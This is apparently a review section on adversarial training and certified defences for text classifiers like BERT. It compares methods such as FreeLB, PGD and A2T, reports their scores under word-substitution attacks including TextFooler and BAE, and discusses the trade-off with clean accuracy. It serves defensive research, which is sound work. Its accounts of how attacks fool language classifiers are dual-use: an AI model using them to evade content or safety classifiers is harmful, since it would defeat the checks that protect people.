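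The BERT classifier minimises four losses: the ordinary loss, a gradient penalty with a weight of 0.01, a virtual adversarial training loss with a weight of 0.5, and a term that aligns the model's attention with scores for each word's importance. The gradient penalty also contains the norm of the model's parameters, so it penalises large parameters as well as large input gradients.

The full method had mixed results on ordinary test data. Li, He and colleagues measured macro F1, the average across classes of a score that combines precision and recall.

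| Dataset | Ordinary training | Full method | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST, film-review sentences | 90.1 | 89.7 | −0.4 |
| IMDb, film reviews | 91.1 | 91.3 | +0.2 |
| Yelp reviews | 96.9 | 96.1 | −0.8 |
| Amazon, digital music | 70.6 | 72.4 | +1.8 |
| Amazon, groceries | 70.2 | 71.3 | +1.1 |
| Amazon, musical instruments | 71.5 | 72.9 | +1.4 |

The Yelp result is the clearest loss because, with 38,000 test reviews, the standard error of an accuracy near 96% is about 0.1 points, and that of F1 should be similar if the classes are balanced. The gains on the Amazon datasets came where ordinary training scored much lower. This would fit Goodfellow and colleagues' view that adversarial training helps a model that overfits, but the table does not show whether these models were overfitting.

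Li, He and colleagues retrained their method on SST with parts removed to see what each contributed. Removing the gradient penalty and virtual adversarial training together raised F1 from 89.7 to 90.6. Keeping both but removing the explanation term reduced F1 to 85.2, with a standard deviation of 2.8 points, nearly 5 points below ordinary training. These results suggest that the two robustness terms lower performance on SST and that the explanation term recovers much of the loss.

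Li, He and colleagues did not report an F1 score with only the gradient penalty removed, so their ablation does not isolate the penalty's effect on accuracy. They did remove the penalty and virtual adversarial training separately when they evaluated the explanations. With word scores computed by DeepLift, sufficiency was 0.71 for the full method, 0.32 without the gradient penalty, 0.31 without virtual adversarial training, and 0.42 without either. Removing one term lowered sufficiency more than removing both, so the two terms' effects depend on each other and cannot be separated by subtracting one score from another.

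Li, He and colleagues also tested their classifier against an attack on 400 IMDb reviews. The attack, based on the CheckList testing method, expands or contracts phrases and replaces named entities. Accuracy under attack was 84.8% for the ordinary classifier and 90.0% for theirs, and the attack success rate fell from 11.7% to 3.2%. Clean accuracy on the same reviews fell from 96.0% to 93.0%, a difference of 12 reviews.

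Robustness improved in this sample, since accuracy under attack rose even though clean accuracy fell. But names and contractions rarely express an opinion, so a sentiment classifier can ignore them with little loss of accuracy. TextFooler is a much harder test because it targets the words that most influence the prediction. The result also comes from the full method, including virtual adversarial training, so the gain can't be attributed to any one part of it.

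### Penalties on words known to mislead

Ghitu and colleagues instead used a gradient penalty to teach a classifier to ignore shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data but have no real connection with it. A mask marks the shortcut tokens, and the penalty applies only to the gradients at those tokens. For the earlier sentence "a dull film", a mask on "film" would discourage the classifier from using that word without penalizing its response to "dull".

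They tested the method on IMDb reviews they had altered. Every positive training review began with "spielberg" and every negative one with "jonah". In each test review, one of the two words appeared at a random position, regardless of the label. Ordinary BERT scored 50.0% on average and 0.1% on its worst group of reviews, as one would expect from a classifier that had learned only the two added words.

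Penalizing the gradients at the masked tokens raised average accuracy to 71.4% and worst-group accuracy to 64.7%. Worst-group accuracy varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of almost 20 points.

Ghitu and colleagues argued that the gradient at one input is unreliable because it can change sharply nearby. Their adversarial version replaces each shortcut word with whichever word from a list of known shortcuts gives the largest gradient, then penalises the gradients in the altered text. This raised average accuracy to 86.8% and worst-group accuracy to 83.0%. The improvement suggests that gradient penalties on text should account for actual word replacements, although the test measured reliance on two planted words, not resistance to synonym swaps.

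These figures measure accuracy on reviews from a different distribution than the training data, so they are not clean accuracy. On reviews with the same planted words as the training data, a classifier could get almost perfect accuracy from the first word alone. A penalty that stops it from using that word could only lower its accuracy on those reviews, even though it would make the classifier more useful.

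The method is also hard to use against word-substitution attacks. The defender must know in advance which tokens should have no influence, but an attacker can replace words the classifier needs, such as "dull". Including every replaceable word in the mask would restore the ordinary penalty, which also reduces sensitivity to words that should determine the label.

Even a selective penalty can lower average accuracy on images. On photographs of skin lesions, some of which contained coloured patches unrelated to the diagnosis, the simple masked penalty raised worst-group accuracy from 51.7% to 63.0% but lowered average accuracy from 82.0% to 72.5%. Ghitu and colleagues found that the network had become insensitive to the relevant parts of the image as well as to the patches.

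### Guarantees from bounded sensitivity

A gradient penalty reduces sensitivity at the training examples but guarantees nothing about other inputs. Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, penalise an upper limit that holds throughout the allowed range of inputs. They call the table of these limits a growth-bound matrix, M. If F is the function computed by part of the network, then each entry satisfies

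|∂Fᵢ/∂xⱼ| ≤ Mᵢⱼ

for every allowed input. A shift δ can then change output i by at most

Mᵢ₁|δ₁| + Mᵢ₂|δ₂| + …

Training minimises (1 − β) times the ordinary loss plus β times the sum of the entries of M. A larger β gives tighter limits and puts less weight on fitting the labels.

The earlier logistic classifier, with weights (3, 4) and a margin of 2, illustrates the guarantee with limits of 3 and 4. If a synonym shifts an embedding by (0.3, −0.2), the margin can change by at most 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7, so the label cannot change. The actual change is only 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1, because the two effects partly cancel. If the classifier added up the same weighted sum for two words and an attacker made this swap at both, the upper bound would be 3.4 and the guarantee would fail, even though the margin would change by only 0.2.

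Bouri and Saoud derive the limits for LSTMs, convolutional networks, and S4, a sequence model that updates its internal state by a linear rule. In S4, each limit comes directly from the weights because the slope is the same everywhere. An LSTM's slope depends on its input and state, so the method must find the slope's largest possible value.

In both recurrent models, changes can accumulate from word to word. Suppose the internal state is a single number and each swapped word can change it by at most 0.1. If at most 90% of any earlier change carries over to the next word, the total change cannot exceed 1.0. If up to 110% carries over, the limit reaches 5.7 after 20 words. Keeping the limits small enough to prove anything about a long review may therefore restrict what the model can learn.

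Certified accuracy is the share of test examples that a classifier labels correctly and for which a method proves that no allowed substitution can change the label. Bouri and Saoud report 84.3% on IMDb, about 16.7% above interval bound propagation, an older method that passes a range of possible values through each layer. Clean accuracy cannot be lower than certified accuracy, so their classifier labels at least 84.3% of unaltered reviews correctly.

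The guarantee covers only the listed substitutes, which Bouri and Saoud take from the nearest words in embedding space. They criticise other certified defences for assuming that the defender knows the attacker's synonyms, but their own definition of robustness also depends on a fixed synonym set.

Other certificates limit the Levenshtein distance, the number of characters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one text into another. A guarantee for one or two edits covers many misspellings but few synonyms, since changing "dull" to "dreary" takes five edits. "The ending is now convincing" and "The ending is not convincing" have opposite meanings but differ by one character, so a classifier that labels both correctly cannot be robust to all one-character edits.

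Bouri and Saoud's limits do not cover transformers. Their method includes BERT only as a possible source of word embeddings for another classifier. Attention is harder to bound because it multiplies several quantities that all depend on the input, and the limits on those quantities multiply too. Similarly, Ghitu and colleagues used interval bounds to certify small image networks, but their BERT experiments relied on random or adversarial word replacements, which provide no guarantee.

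## Adversarial-training experiments from small to large perturbations

The first researchers to apply adversarial training to text wanted to improve accuracy on ordinary test data, and they usually did so with small perturbations. Others later used larger perturbations to resist word-substitution attacks, and their findings about clean accuracy conflict. Li and colleagues reported in 2021 that clean accuracy and robustness could rise together. In 2025, Zhu, Liu and colleagues reported that clean accuracy fell as robustness rose, although two of their four datasets were the same as Li and colleagues'.

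### Fewer errors on IMDb reviews

In 2016 Miyato and colleagues trained an LSTM on 25,000 labelled film reviews from IMDb and tested it on another 25,000. They had already trained the network to predict words, using the labelled reviews and 50,000 unlabelled ones. As a control, they replaced the adversarial shifts with Gaussian noise.

| Training method | Test error |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.39% |
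| Random noise, labelled reviews | 7.20% |
| Random noise, labelled and unlabelled reviews | 6.78% |
| Adversarial | 6.21% |
| Virtual adversarial | 5.91% |

Adversarial training lowered the error by 1.18 points. The standard error of this difference would be 0.23 points if the two classifiers had been tested on separate samples of 25,000 reviews, and it should be smaller because both were tested on the same reviews. Miyato and colleagues did not report how many training runs they did for IMDb, but Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2018) re-implemented both methods for *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text* and got similar error rates (6.12% and 5.69%), so a lucky run is unlikely to explain the improvement.

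Adding noise to the labelled reviews lowered the error by 0.19 points, less than one standard error. Adding noise to all the reviews lowered it by 0.61 points, about two-fifths of the gain from virtual adversarial training. Most of the benefit on IMDb therefore came from choosing the direction of the shift.

Adversarial training also reduced the error on Amazon electronics reviews (from 6.24% to 5.61%), Reuters news topics (7.40% to 7.12%) and Wikipedia page categories (0.90% to 0.79%). These differences are between 1.7 and 3 times their standard errors.

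The exception was virtual adversarial training on Rotten Tomatoes, a collection of short film-review snippets, where the error rose from 17.9% to 19.1%. With 1,066 test snippets in each of five random splits, the increase could be due to chance. Miyato and colleagues suspected that the virtual loss had outweighed the ordinary one. Each training step used 64 labelled snippets for the ordinary loss and 512 texts for the virtual loss, so the classifier could reduce its training loss by giving stable answers even when they were wrong. When they added the adversarial loss, which uses the true labels, the error fell to 16.6%.

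Adversarial training also changed the embeddings. "Bad" was the third-nearest neighbour of "good" in the ordinary model and the nineteenth after adversarial training. A ball of a given size around "good" is then less likely to contain "bad", which may be one reason small perturbations did not hurt accuracy here.

### FreeLB and SMART on GLUE

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues reported similar gains for transformers in 2019. Their method, FreeLB, raised BERT's average score on the GLUE test sets from 78.3 to 79.4. With an ensemble of seven models per task, it also raised the average for RoBERTa-large, a bigger model of the same kind with more pre-training, from 88.5 to 88.8.

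Sentiment classification contributed almost nothing to BERT's gain. Accuracy on SST-2 rose from 93.5% to 93.6%, or about two of the 1,821 test sentences. The larger gains were on sentence-pair tasks. Accuracy rose from 66.4% to 70.1% on RTE, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, and from 84.6% to 85.7% on MNLI, a much larger task of the same type. On MRPC, where the model judges whether two sentences are paraphrases, accuracy fell from 84.8% to 83.5%.

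Zhu, Cheng and colleagues also trained RoBERTa-large with five random seeds and compared median scores on the GLUE development sets. Standard deviations across seeds are in brackets.

| Task | Ordinary | FreeLB | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA, grammaticality | 67.57 (1.3) | 71.12 (0.9) | 3.55 |
| RTE, inference | 85.61 (1.7) | 88.13 (1.2) | 2.52 |
| MRPC, paraphrase | 90.69 (0.5) | 91.42 (0.7) | 0.73 |
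| STS-B, similarity | 92.20 (0.2) | 92.67 (0.08) | 0.47 |
| SST-2, sentiment | 96.56 (0.3) | 96.79 (0.2) | 0.23 |

The CoLA gain is well outside the variation between seeds, while the SST-2 gain amounts to two more sentences classified correctly out of 872. The comparison also somewhat favours FreeLB, because Zhu, Cheng and colleagues chose the best perturbation size, step size and number of steps for each task, and ordinary training has no such settings.

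Plain PGD did not clearly lower accuracy in their experiments either. Among the models whose robustness they compared, PGD scored 87.41 on RTE, 70.84 on CoLA and 91.17 on MRPC, while ordinary training scored 86.69, 69.91 and 91.67. PGD's loss leaves out the unaltered text, so a model can apparently keep its accuracy without a separate clean loss if the perturbation is small enough.

They measured robustness by searching for the largest rise in loss close to each example, using 2,000 PGD steps. FreeLB had the smallest median rise on all three tasks. But they ran no word-substitution attacks, so these results are little evidence of resistance to real changes of wording.

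Jiang and colleagues reported that SMART, which combines very small adversarial perturbations with limits on how far each update changes the predictions, also improved GLUE results for BERT and RoBERTa. In 2025, Zhu, Liu and colleagues tested SMART with BERT on four datasets. Clean accuracy rose by 0.3 to 1.2 points on three and fell by 0.5 on SST-2. Accuracy under TextFooler attacks changed by −0.3 to +2.3 points, so SMART added little robustness.

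### Random noise as a control

In *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse*, Aghajanyan and colleagues (2020) questioned whether fine-tuning needs an adversarial search. Their method, R3F, adds random noise to the embeddings and penalises the resulting change in the model's predictions. It needs less compute than SMART or FreeLB because it takes no gradient steps on the input. They reported that R3F outperformed both and improved on the best known results for fine-tuning RoBERTa on GLUE.

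Their explanation is that ordinary fine-tuning damages the general-purpose representations a model learned in pre-training, and that R3F preserves them. If so, adversarial training may also have raised accuracy on GLUE by preserving these representations, and perturbing inputs in the worst-case direction may have mattered little.

Miyato and colleagues had found that noise helped much less than adversarial shifts when they swapped one for the other and kept the rest of the method the same. R3F also differs from FreeLB in its loss, which compares two predictions, while FreeLB's loss uses the true label. The R3F result suggests that a model can get comparable gains on GLUE without adversarial search, but because of this difference it does not show that random directions are better than adversarial ones.

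*Representation Projection Invariance Mitigates Representation Collapse* (2022) leaves FreeLB and SMART out of its comparison because of the R3F result, so it doesn't independently check that result.

Random noise would probably be a weaker defence against attack, because it hardly ever points in the direction that does the most damage.

### FreeLB without the norm bound

Li and colleagues suspected that the usual perturbations were too small to protect against word swaps. Their method, FreeLB++, removes the projection step that keeps perturbations within a fixed-size ball and takes more gradient steps, apparently 30 on AG News and 10 on IMDb. The table compares FreeLB++ with ordinary BERT.

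| Dataset and method | Clean accuracy | TextFooler | TextBugger | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, ordinary | 94.5 | 19.1 | 23.5 | 27.2 |
| AG News, FreeLB++ | 95.1 | 51.5 | 55.9 | 41.8 |
| IMDb, ordinary | 92.1 | 10.3 | 5.3 | 5.8 |
| IMDb, FreeLB++ | 93.2 | 45.3 | 42.9 | 39.9 |

BERT-Attack, like BAE, uses a BERT model to propose replacement words. The gains in robustness are far larger than sampling error. On the 1,000 attacked AG News items, accuracy under TextFooler rose by 32.4 points, with a standard error of about 2 points.

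The evidence on clean accuracy is weaker. The gain of 1.1 points on IMDb is almost five times its standard error of 0.23. The gain on AG News is 0.6 points with a standard error of 0.36, so it could be due to chance. Neither standard error includes variation between training runs.

Li and colleagues also varied the size limit ε on AG News.

| Method | ε | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under TextFooler |
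|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.01 | 94.9 | 21.8 |
| PGD | 0.1 | 95.3 | 43.6 |
| PGD | 1 | 95.2 | 45.2 |
| FreeLB | 0.01 | 95.4 | 30.5 |
| FreeLB | 0.1 | 95.5 | 36.1 |
| FreeLB | 1 | 94.9 | 45.8 |

They concluded that both kinds of accuracy rise with ε, but this holds only up to ε = 0.1. Between 0.1 and 1, PGD's clean accuracy hardly changed, while FreeLB's fell by 0.6 points and its accuracy under TextFooler rose by 9.7 points. Clean accuracy stayed above ordinary BERT's 94.5% in every setting. Larger perturbations did not help FreeLB against BERT-Attack, where its accuracy was 43.6% at ε = 0.01 and 42.5% at ε = 1.

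Removing the limit altogether gave exactly the same scores as ε = 1, probably because the shifts never reached that length.

When Li and colleagues increased the number of steps without limiting the perturbation size, clean accuracy peaked at 5 steps for both methods. Accuracy under attack peaked at 10 steps for PGD and 30 for FreeLB. Both measures improved up to 5 steps, but further gains in robustness came with lower clean accuracy. Li and colleagues suggested that very long searches produce examples too unlike the original text. But with a fixed step size, more steps also allow a larger perturbation, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of step count from that of perturbation size.

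### Larger steps and lower clean accuracy

Zhu, Liu and colleagues trained BERT on SST-2 with PGD and FreeLB, varying the step size from 0.01 to 0.07. As the step size grew, accuracy under attack rose and clean accuracy fell. PGD lost much more clean accuracy than FreeLB.

Training failed to converge when the steps were too large, but FreeLB tolerated larger steps than PGD. Zhu, Liu and colleagues attributed the difference to their Taylor decomposition of the loss, in which PGD gives more weight to the adversarial part.

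Their main experiments used a step size of 0.04. The standard errors below treat the two classifiers as if they had been tested on separate samples.

| Dataset | Ordinary BERT | PGD | Change with PGD | Standard error | FreeLB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 92.32 | 89.11 | −3.21 | 1.4 | 92.20 |
| QNLI | 90.60 | 87.00 | −3.60 | 0.6 | 89.60 |
| IMDb | 91.21 | 90.43 | −0.78 | 0.3 | 92.14 |
| AG News | 91.90 | 90.82 | −1.08 | 0.5 | 91.20 |

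QNLI is the task of deciding whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. Its standard error was calculated on the assumption that the scores come from all 5,460 test examples. It would be 1.4 points if they come from a sample of 1,000, which their rounding to a tenth of a point may suggest.

Accuracy fell with PGD on all four datasets, each time by more than twice the standard error, so sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the losses. Variation between training runs could matter more, but Zhu, Liu and colleagues reported neither the number of seeds nor a measure of spread. If accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.5 points across seeds, the total standard error would be about 0.75 points for IMDb and 0.84 for AG News, and neither loss would be clear by itself. The QNLI loss would still be clear if the test used the full set, while the SST-2 loss would be about twice its standard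 error.

FreeLB's changes were smaller and mixed. It misclassified one more of the 872 sentences in SST-2, lost 1.0 point on QNLI and 0.7 on AG News, and gained 0.9 on IMDb.

The next table shows what the defences gained under TextFooler.

| Dataset | Ordinary BERT | PGD | FreeLB |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 8.14 | 12.96 | 9.98 |
| QNLI | 8.80 | 11.30 | 14.40 |
| IMDb | 24.48 | 26.31 | 27.50 |
| AG News | 20.50 | 37.20 | 32.33 |

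On SST-2, the PGD-trained model correctly classified 28 fewer clean sentences and 42 more under attack, but TextFooler still fooled it on 87% of the sentences. The trade-off was much better on AG News, where accuracy rose 16.7 points under attack and fell 1.1 points on clean text.

The results of Zhu, Liu and colleagues do not fully support their conclusion that existing methods can hardly improve robustness without lowering clean accuracy. On IMDb, FreeLB had higher robustness and clean accuracy than ordinary BERT. On AG News, TAVAT raised accuracy under TextFooler from 20.50% to 39.70%, and its clean accuracy of 92.17% was slightly above ordinary BERT's.

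PGD was also not consistently more robust than FreeLB, so a larger loss of clean accuracy did not reliably bring more robustness. FreeLB did better under TextFooler on QNLI and IMDb. On SST-2 it did better under TextBugger (34.06% against 32.22%) and BAE (37.73% against 35.21%), even though PGD had lost far more clean accuracy.

PGD reduced clean accuracy less in two newer relatives of BERT. On SST-2, RoBERTa-base fell from 95.07% to 94.27% and DeBERTa-v3-base from 95.99% to 95.18%. Each drop amounts to seven sentences, less than one standard error. Accuracy under TextFooler rose from 6.19% to 11.47% for RoBERTa but only from 12.60% to 13.99% for DeBERTa. Zhu, Liu and colleagues noted that these models tolerate larger perturbations than BERT. The same perturbation may be smaller relative to their embeddings, so the result does not show that newer models avoid the loss in general.

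### What reweighting the steps recovers

Zhu, Liu and colleagues proposed learned step weights as a remedy, aiming to find the most damaging combination of gradient steps. The table shows their results from adding the method to PGD.

| Model and dataset | Ordinary | PGD | PGD with learned weights | Change under TextFooler, relative to PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SST-2 | 92.32 | 89.11 | 88.99 | +3.10 |
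| BERT, QNLI | 90.60 | 87.00 | 87.90 | +5.50 |
| BERT, IMDb | 91.21 | 90.43 | 90.56 | +0.81 |
| BERT, AG News | 91.90 | 90.82 | 91.10 | +1.50 |
| RoBERTa, SST-2 | 95.07 | 94.27 | 94.95 | +0.35 |
| DeBERTa, SST-2 | 95.99 | 95.18 | 95.76 | +0.51 |

With BERT, the method recovered at most 0.9 points of clean accuracy, about a quarter of what PGD had lost, and on SST-2 it recovered nothing. Zhu, Liu and colleagues say that it does not sacrifice clean accuracy, but they are mainly comparing it with PGD. Their SST-2 classifier is still 3.3 points less accurate than ordinary BERT. With RoBERTa and DeBERTa, the method recovered most of the loss, but the recovery amounts to six and five sentences, respectively.

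The benefit under attack also varied. Adding the weights to FreeLB raised accuracy under TextFooler by 5.7 points on SST-2 and 2.2 on QNLI but lowered it slightly on IMDb and AG News. With TAVAT it fell by 1.7 points on IMDb and 2.4 on AG News. (Three of the QNLI figures involving TAVAT are identical to figures for SST-2, which suggests a copying error, so they are best left aside.)

The perturbation may also have changed in size. Zhu, Liu and colleagues multiplied the combined shift by β, which they set to the number of steps for PGD. The method starts out as plain PGD if the learned weights start at one divided by the number of steps, but the paper gives their starting value as 1. That would make the first shifts several times longer unless the program rescales the weights. Without a comparison at equal shift lengths, it is unclear how much the learned weights contributed.

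Adding reworded sentences to the training data had a much larger effect. Zhu, Liu and colleagues used TextFooler to generate altered sentences from the SST-2 training set, added them to it, and trained BERT on the enlarged set with their weighted PGD. Clean accuracy was 92.7%, slightly above ordinary BERT, and accuracy under TextFooler was 52.5%, compared with 16.1% without the extra sentences. The result is inflated because the same attack was used for training and testing. Still, it suggests that training on embedding shifts alone leaves out much of what a classifier needs to learn about word swaps.

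### Robust overfitting

In 2023, Zhu and Rao found that BERT memorised the shifted sentences it was trained on. This problem, called robust overfitting, helps explain why training against embedding shifts protects so little. Miyato and colleagues had already seen a milder form in their LSTM, which eventually overfitted the task of resisting perturbations when it trained only on labelled reviews.

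Zhu and Rao checked for memorisation by attacking the training sentences again from new random starting points. The models still resisted attacks of about ten steps, the number used in training. Longer attacks sharply reduced their accuracy, even on sentences repeated many times in training.

Since more dropout and a penalty on large weights did not solve the problem, they tried flooding, which stops the training loss from falling below a chosen level b. The program replaces the loss J with

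|J − b| + b

If b = 0.1 and the loss has fallen to 0.04, the new loss is 0.16, and minimising it raises the original loss towards 0.1, so the model never becomes fully confident on the shifted training examples. With flooding, the loss on shifted test sentences no longer rose during training.

The benefit against word swaps was less consistent. Zhu and Rao trained with ten steps of 0.01 and tested on SST-2.

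| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under TextFooler |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.97 | 7.00 |
| FreeLB | 92.32 | 8.94 |
| FreeLB with flooding | 92.66 | 11.93 |
| TAVAT | 92.66 | 14.56 |
| TAVAT with flooding | 93.58 | 11.24 |

Flooding raised FreeLB's clean accuracy and its accuracy under TextFooler. It also raised TAVAT's clean accuracy but lowered its accuracy under TextFooler. Without adversarial training, flooding gave no clear gain in robustness.

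FreeLB's accuracy on SST-2 was around 80% when a ten-step PGD attack shifted the test embeddings, but only 8.94% under TextFooler, which swaps words. A classifier can thus withstand most of the embedding shifts it was trained against and still misclassify almost every sentence an attacker rewords. Robust overfitting explains part of the gap between training and test performance under PGD, but not this much larger gap between accuracy under embedding shifts and under word swaps.

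All the adversarially trained models in the table were at least as accurate as ordinary BERT on unaltered sentences, although FreeLB classified only three to six more sentences correctly.

### Perturbation size, number of steps and weight on clean text

Several of these experiments used the same 872 SST-2 sentences, so their results can be compared as counts of correct labels.

| Model and method | Step size | Ordinary | Defended | Difference in correct sentences |
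|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large, FreeLB (2019) | 0.1, two steps | 96.56 | 96.79 | +2 |
| BERT, FreeLB (2023) | 0.01, ten steps | 91.97 | 92.32 | +3 |
| BERT, TAVAT (2023) | 0.01, ten steps | 91.97 | 92.66 | +6 |
| BERT, FreeLB (2025) | 0.04 | 92.32 | 92.20 | −1 |
| BERT, TAVAT (2025) | 0.04 | 92.32 | 91.40 | −8 |
| BERT, PGD (2025) | 0.04 | 92.32 | 89.11 | −28 |

For two BERT classifiers with accuracy near 92%, the standard error of the difference in correctly classified sentences is about 11. Only the PGD result is clearly outside that range. Ordinary BERT's results in the 2023 and 2025 experiments differed by three sentences, as much as FreeLB gained in 2023.

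Perturbation size is the best-tested explanation for the conflicting results. FreeLB's clean accuracy was lower at the largest perturbations than at smaller ones, both when Li and colleagues varied the norm bound and when Zhu, Liu and colleagues varied the step size. The small-perturbation results of Miyato and colleagues and of Zhu, Cheng and colleagues fit this pattern, as does the accuracy gain that Altinisik and colleagues found.

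Step size alone is a poor guide to how strong the training was. The 2019 FreeLB experiment used larger steps than the 2025 PGD experiment, but two-step FreeLB trains only on the random start and the point after the first step, so the adversarial part of its shift was at most about 0.1. Ten steps of 0.04, by contrast, can reach 0.4. Zhu, Liu and colleagues used 0.4 as the total in a separate test, but they did not clearly state how many steps they used for their main results.

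That separate test is the only one here that varied the number of steps without changing the total distance they could cover. They trained with PGD using two to seven steps, shortening each step to keep the total at 0.4. Robustness was best at five or six steps. They suggested that more steps lead to robust overfitting but did not measure overfitting at each setting. The number of steps therefore seems to affect robustness independently of perturbation size, but its separate effect on clean accuracy remains unclear.

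Perturbation size also does not fully explain why Li and colleagues and Zhu, Liu and colleagues disagree on AG News and IMDb. On AG News, PGD raised clean accuracy from 94.5% to 95.2% in the 2021 experiments, even without a norm bound, but lowered it from 91.90% to 90.82% in the 2025 experiments. The BERT classifiers trained without PGD differ in clean accuracy by 2.6 points, more than six standard errors, so something else about the training or the input must have differed. Whether a defence helps or hurts could depend on the training conditions.

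Text length may also matter. When the perturbation limit applies to the whole text, a total shift of 0.4 allows an average shift per word of about 0.10 in a 17-word SST-2 sentence and 0.03 in a 201-word IMDb review. PGD reduced accuracy more on SST-2 than on IMDb. But QNLI and AG News texts have almost the same average length, 37 and 40 words, and PGD reduced accuracy by 3.6 points on QNLI and 1.1 on AG News, so the task must matter too.

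The third explanation is the weight training gives to unaltered text. FreeLB, which averages over milder shifts, lost less clean accuracy than PGD on every dataset in the 2025 experiments. But averaging also reduces the typical size of the shift, so this comparison cannot show whether the weighting or the smaller shifts protected accuracy. TRADES includes an explicit clean loss, but in the same experiments it lost between 2.5 and 5.1 points, more than PGD on all four datasets, so a clean loss is not enough on its own to protect accuracy.

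A direct test would use the same perturbations in every run and change only the weight on the clean loss, but none of these experiments did this. Zhu, Liu and colleagues left even the effect of their balancing factor β to later work.

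## Benchmarks that compare defences under the same attacks

Defences are easier to compare when one team trains them all on the same data and runs the same attacks on each. In such benchmarks, word-substitution attacks still fool most classifiers trained with PGD, but the effect of PGD training on clean accuracy varies. Two teams also reported opposite effects for the same word-level training method on the same film reviews.

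### Seven defended versions of BERT

Altinisik and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on IMDb and Rotten Tomatoes (often called MR) and compared ordinary training with seven defences. Two of the defences shift embeddings, using three gradient steps and limiting the shift to a length of 0.003. One is PGD with both a clean and an adversarial loss, and the other, local distribution smoothness (LDS), penalises changes in the model's predictions.

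Three more defences train the model on sentences reworded by A2T, A2T-MLM or BERT-Attack. The other two add paraphrases that are not designed to fool the model. SSMBA masks some words and fills them in with a language model, and back-translation translates a text into another language and back.

The team attacked every model with TextFooler, BAE, the A2T attack and particle swarm optimisation (PSO). PSO improves a population of candidate rewordings at once, replacing words with others that share their basic units of meaning. The table shows clean accuracy and the average success rate of the four attacks.

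| Training method | IMDb, clean accuracy | IMDb, attack success | Rotten Tomatoes, clean accuracy | Rotten Tomatoes, attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.49 | 63.8 | 85.27 | 62.0 |
| PGD | 93.80 | 66.2 | 86.59 | 60.5 |
| LDS | 93.24 | 71.4 | 86.49 | 61.5 |
| A2T | 92.59 | 59.5 | 83.58 | 56.1 |
| A2T-MLM | 92.70 | 49.2 | 83.90 | 57.2 |
| BERT-Attack | 92.63 | 52.6 | 84.61 | 56.1 |
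| SSMBA | 93.49 | 61.0 | 85.24 | 60.3 |
| Back-translation | 93.44 | 41.6 | 84.96 | 56.5 |

PGD raised clean accuracy on both datasets but barely changed the attacks' average success rate. Training on reworded sentences lowered the success rate more, but it also lowered clean accuracy. Back-translation had the best balance of robustness and accuracy on IMDb, where it cut attack success by 22 points with almost no loss of accuracy, although it involves no adversarial search. Altinisik and colleagues suggest that long reviews can be paraphrased in many ways, which would explain why back-translation helped less on the short snippets.

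PGD's gains in clean accuracy are too small to be convincing. If we treat the two classifiers as tested on separate samples, the gain on IMDb is 0.31 points with a standard error of 0.22, and the gain on Rotten Tomatoes is 1.32 points (14 of 1,066 snippets) with a standard error of 1.5. Even if the two classifiers disagreed on only 60 Rotten Tomatoes snippets, a gain of 14 would be less than two standard errors. The benchmark also gives only one figure per model, so we can't tell how much accuracy varied between training runs.

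Word-level training lowers clean accuracy on IMDb by 0.79 to 0.90 points, or about four standard errors. The losses on Rotten Tomatoes could be due to chance.

PGD also improved transfer to Yelp reviews, raising accuracy from 91.24% to 92.11% for models trained on IMDb and from 87.06% to 88.16% for models trained on Rotten Tomatoes. If the test used all 38,000 Yelp reviews, both gains are at least four standard errors. But transfer may vary a lot between training runs. LDS was 0.1 points less accurate than PGD on Rotten Tomatoes but scored 81.80% on Yelp, more than 6 points lower. The three word-level methods scored between 80.41% and 83.62% on Yelp after training on Rotten Tomatoes.

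Altinisik and colleagues attribute PGD's better accuracy to more specialised neurons. They trained separate models to label parts of speech, found the neurons most associated with each label, and checked whether the words that most strongly activated those neurons belonged to that part of speech. Across the eight labels they list, 48 of 73 words matched after PGD and 33 of 71 after ordinary training. The samples are tiny, and for past-tense verbs the matches fell from five out of five to none with PGD. Because the test used part-of-speech labelling, it is also weak evidence about sentiment classification.

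### An average that hides opposite effects

PGD's average attack success rate changed little because it helped against some attacks and hurt against others.

| Attack | IMDb, ordinary | IMDb, PGD | Rotten Tomatoes, ordinary | Rotten Tomatoes, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 80.6 | 94.7 | 82.1 | 87.8 |
| A2T | 59.5 | 43.0 | 33.8 | 20.9 |
| BAE | 68.8 | 61.0 | 52.1 | 52.9 |
| PSO | 46.4 | 66.2 | 79.8 | 80.7 |

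On IMDb, PGD training made BERT much more vulnerable to TextFooler and PSO and much less vulnerable to the A2T attack. The A2T attack ranks words by their input gradients, which PGD training tends to shrink, so it may be picking worse words to replace. This can't be the whole explanation, because BAE also became less successful, even though it ranks words by the effect of deleting them, as TextFooler does.

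The A2T attack also allows only small changes to the text. Very small training shifts might help against slight changes of wording but not against the larger ones that TextFooler allows. In either case, a benchmark with only one of these attacks would have been misleading about PGD.

### Does A2T raise or lower clean accuracy?

*Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, which introduced A2T, reports more favourable results for it. Each model trained for one epoch on ordinary text and three with reworded text added, and each experiment had three runs. SNLI is a sentence-pair task like MNLI. The standard errors again assume separate samples.

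| Model and dataset | Ordinary | A2T | Change | Standard error | TextFooler success, ordinary → A2T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, IMDb | 93.97 | 94.49 | +0.52 | 0.21 | 85.0 → 66.0 |
| BERT, Rotten Tomatoes | 85.40 | 85.61 | +0.21 | 1.5 | 91.6 → 90.6 |
| BERT, Yelp | 96.34 | 96.68 | +0.34 | 0.13 | 55.9 → 57.9 |
| BERT, SNLI | 90.29 | 90.16 | −0.13 | 0.42 | 97.5 → 92.2 |
| RoBERTa, IMDb | 95.26 | 95.57 | +0.31 | 0.19 | 95.2 → 82.4 |
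| RoBERTa, Rotten Tomatoes | 87.52 | 88.03 | +0.51 | 1.4 | 94.4 → 91.0 |
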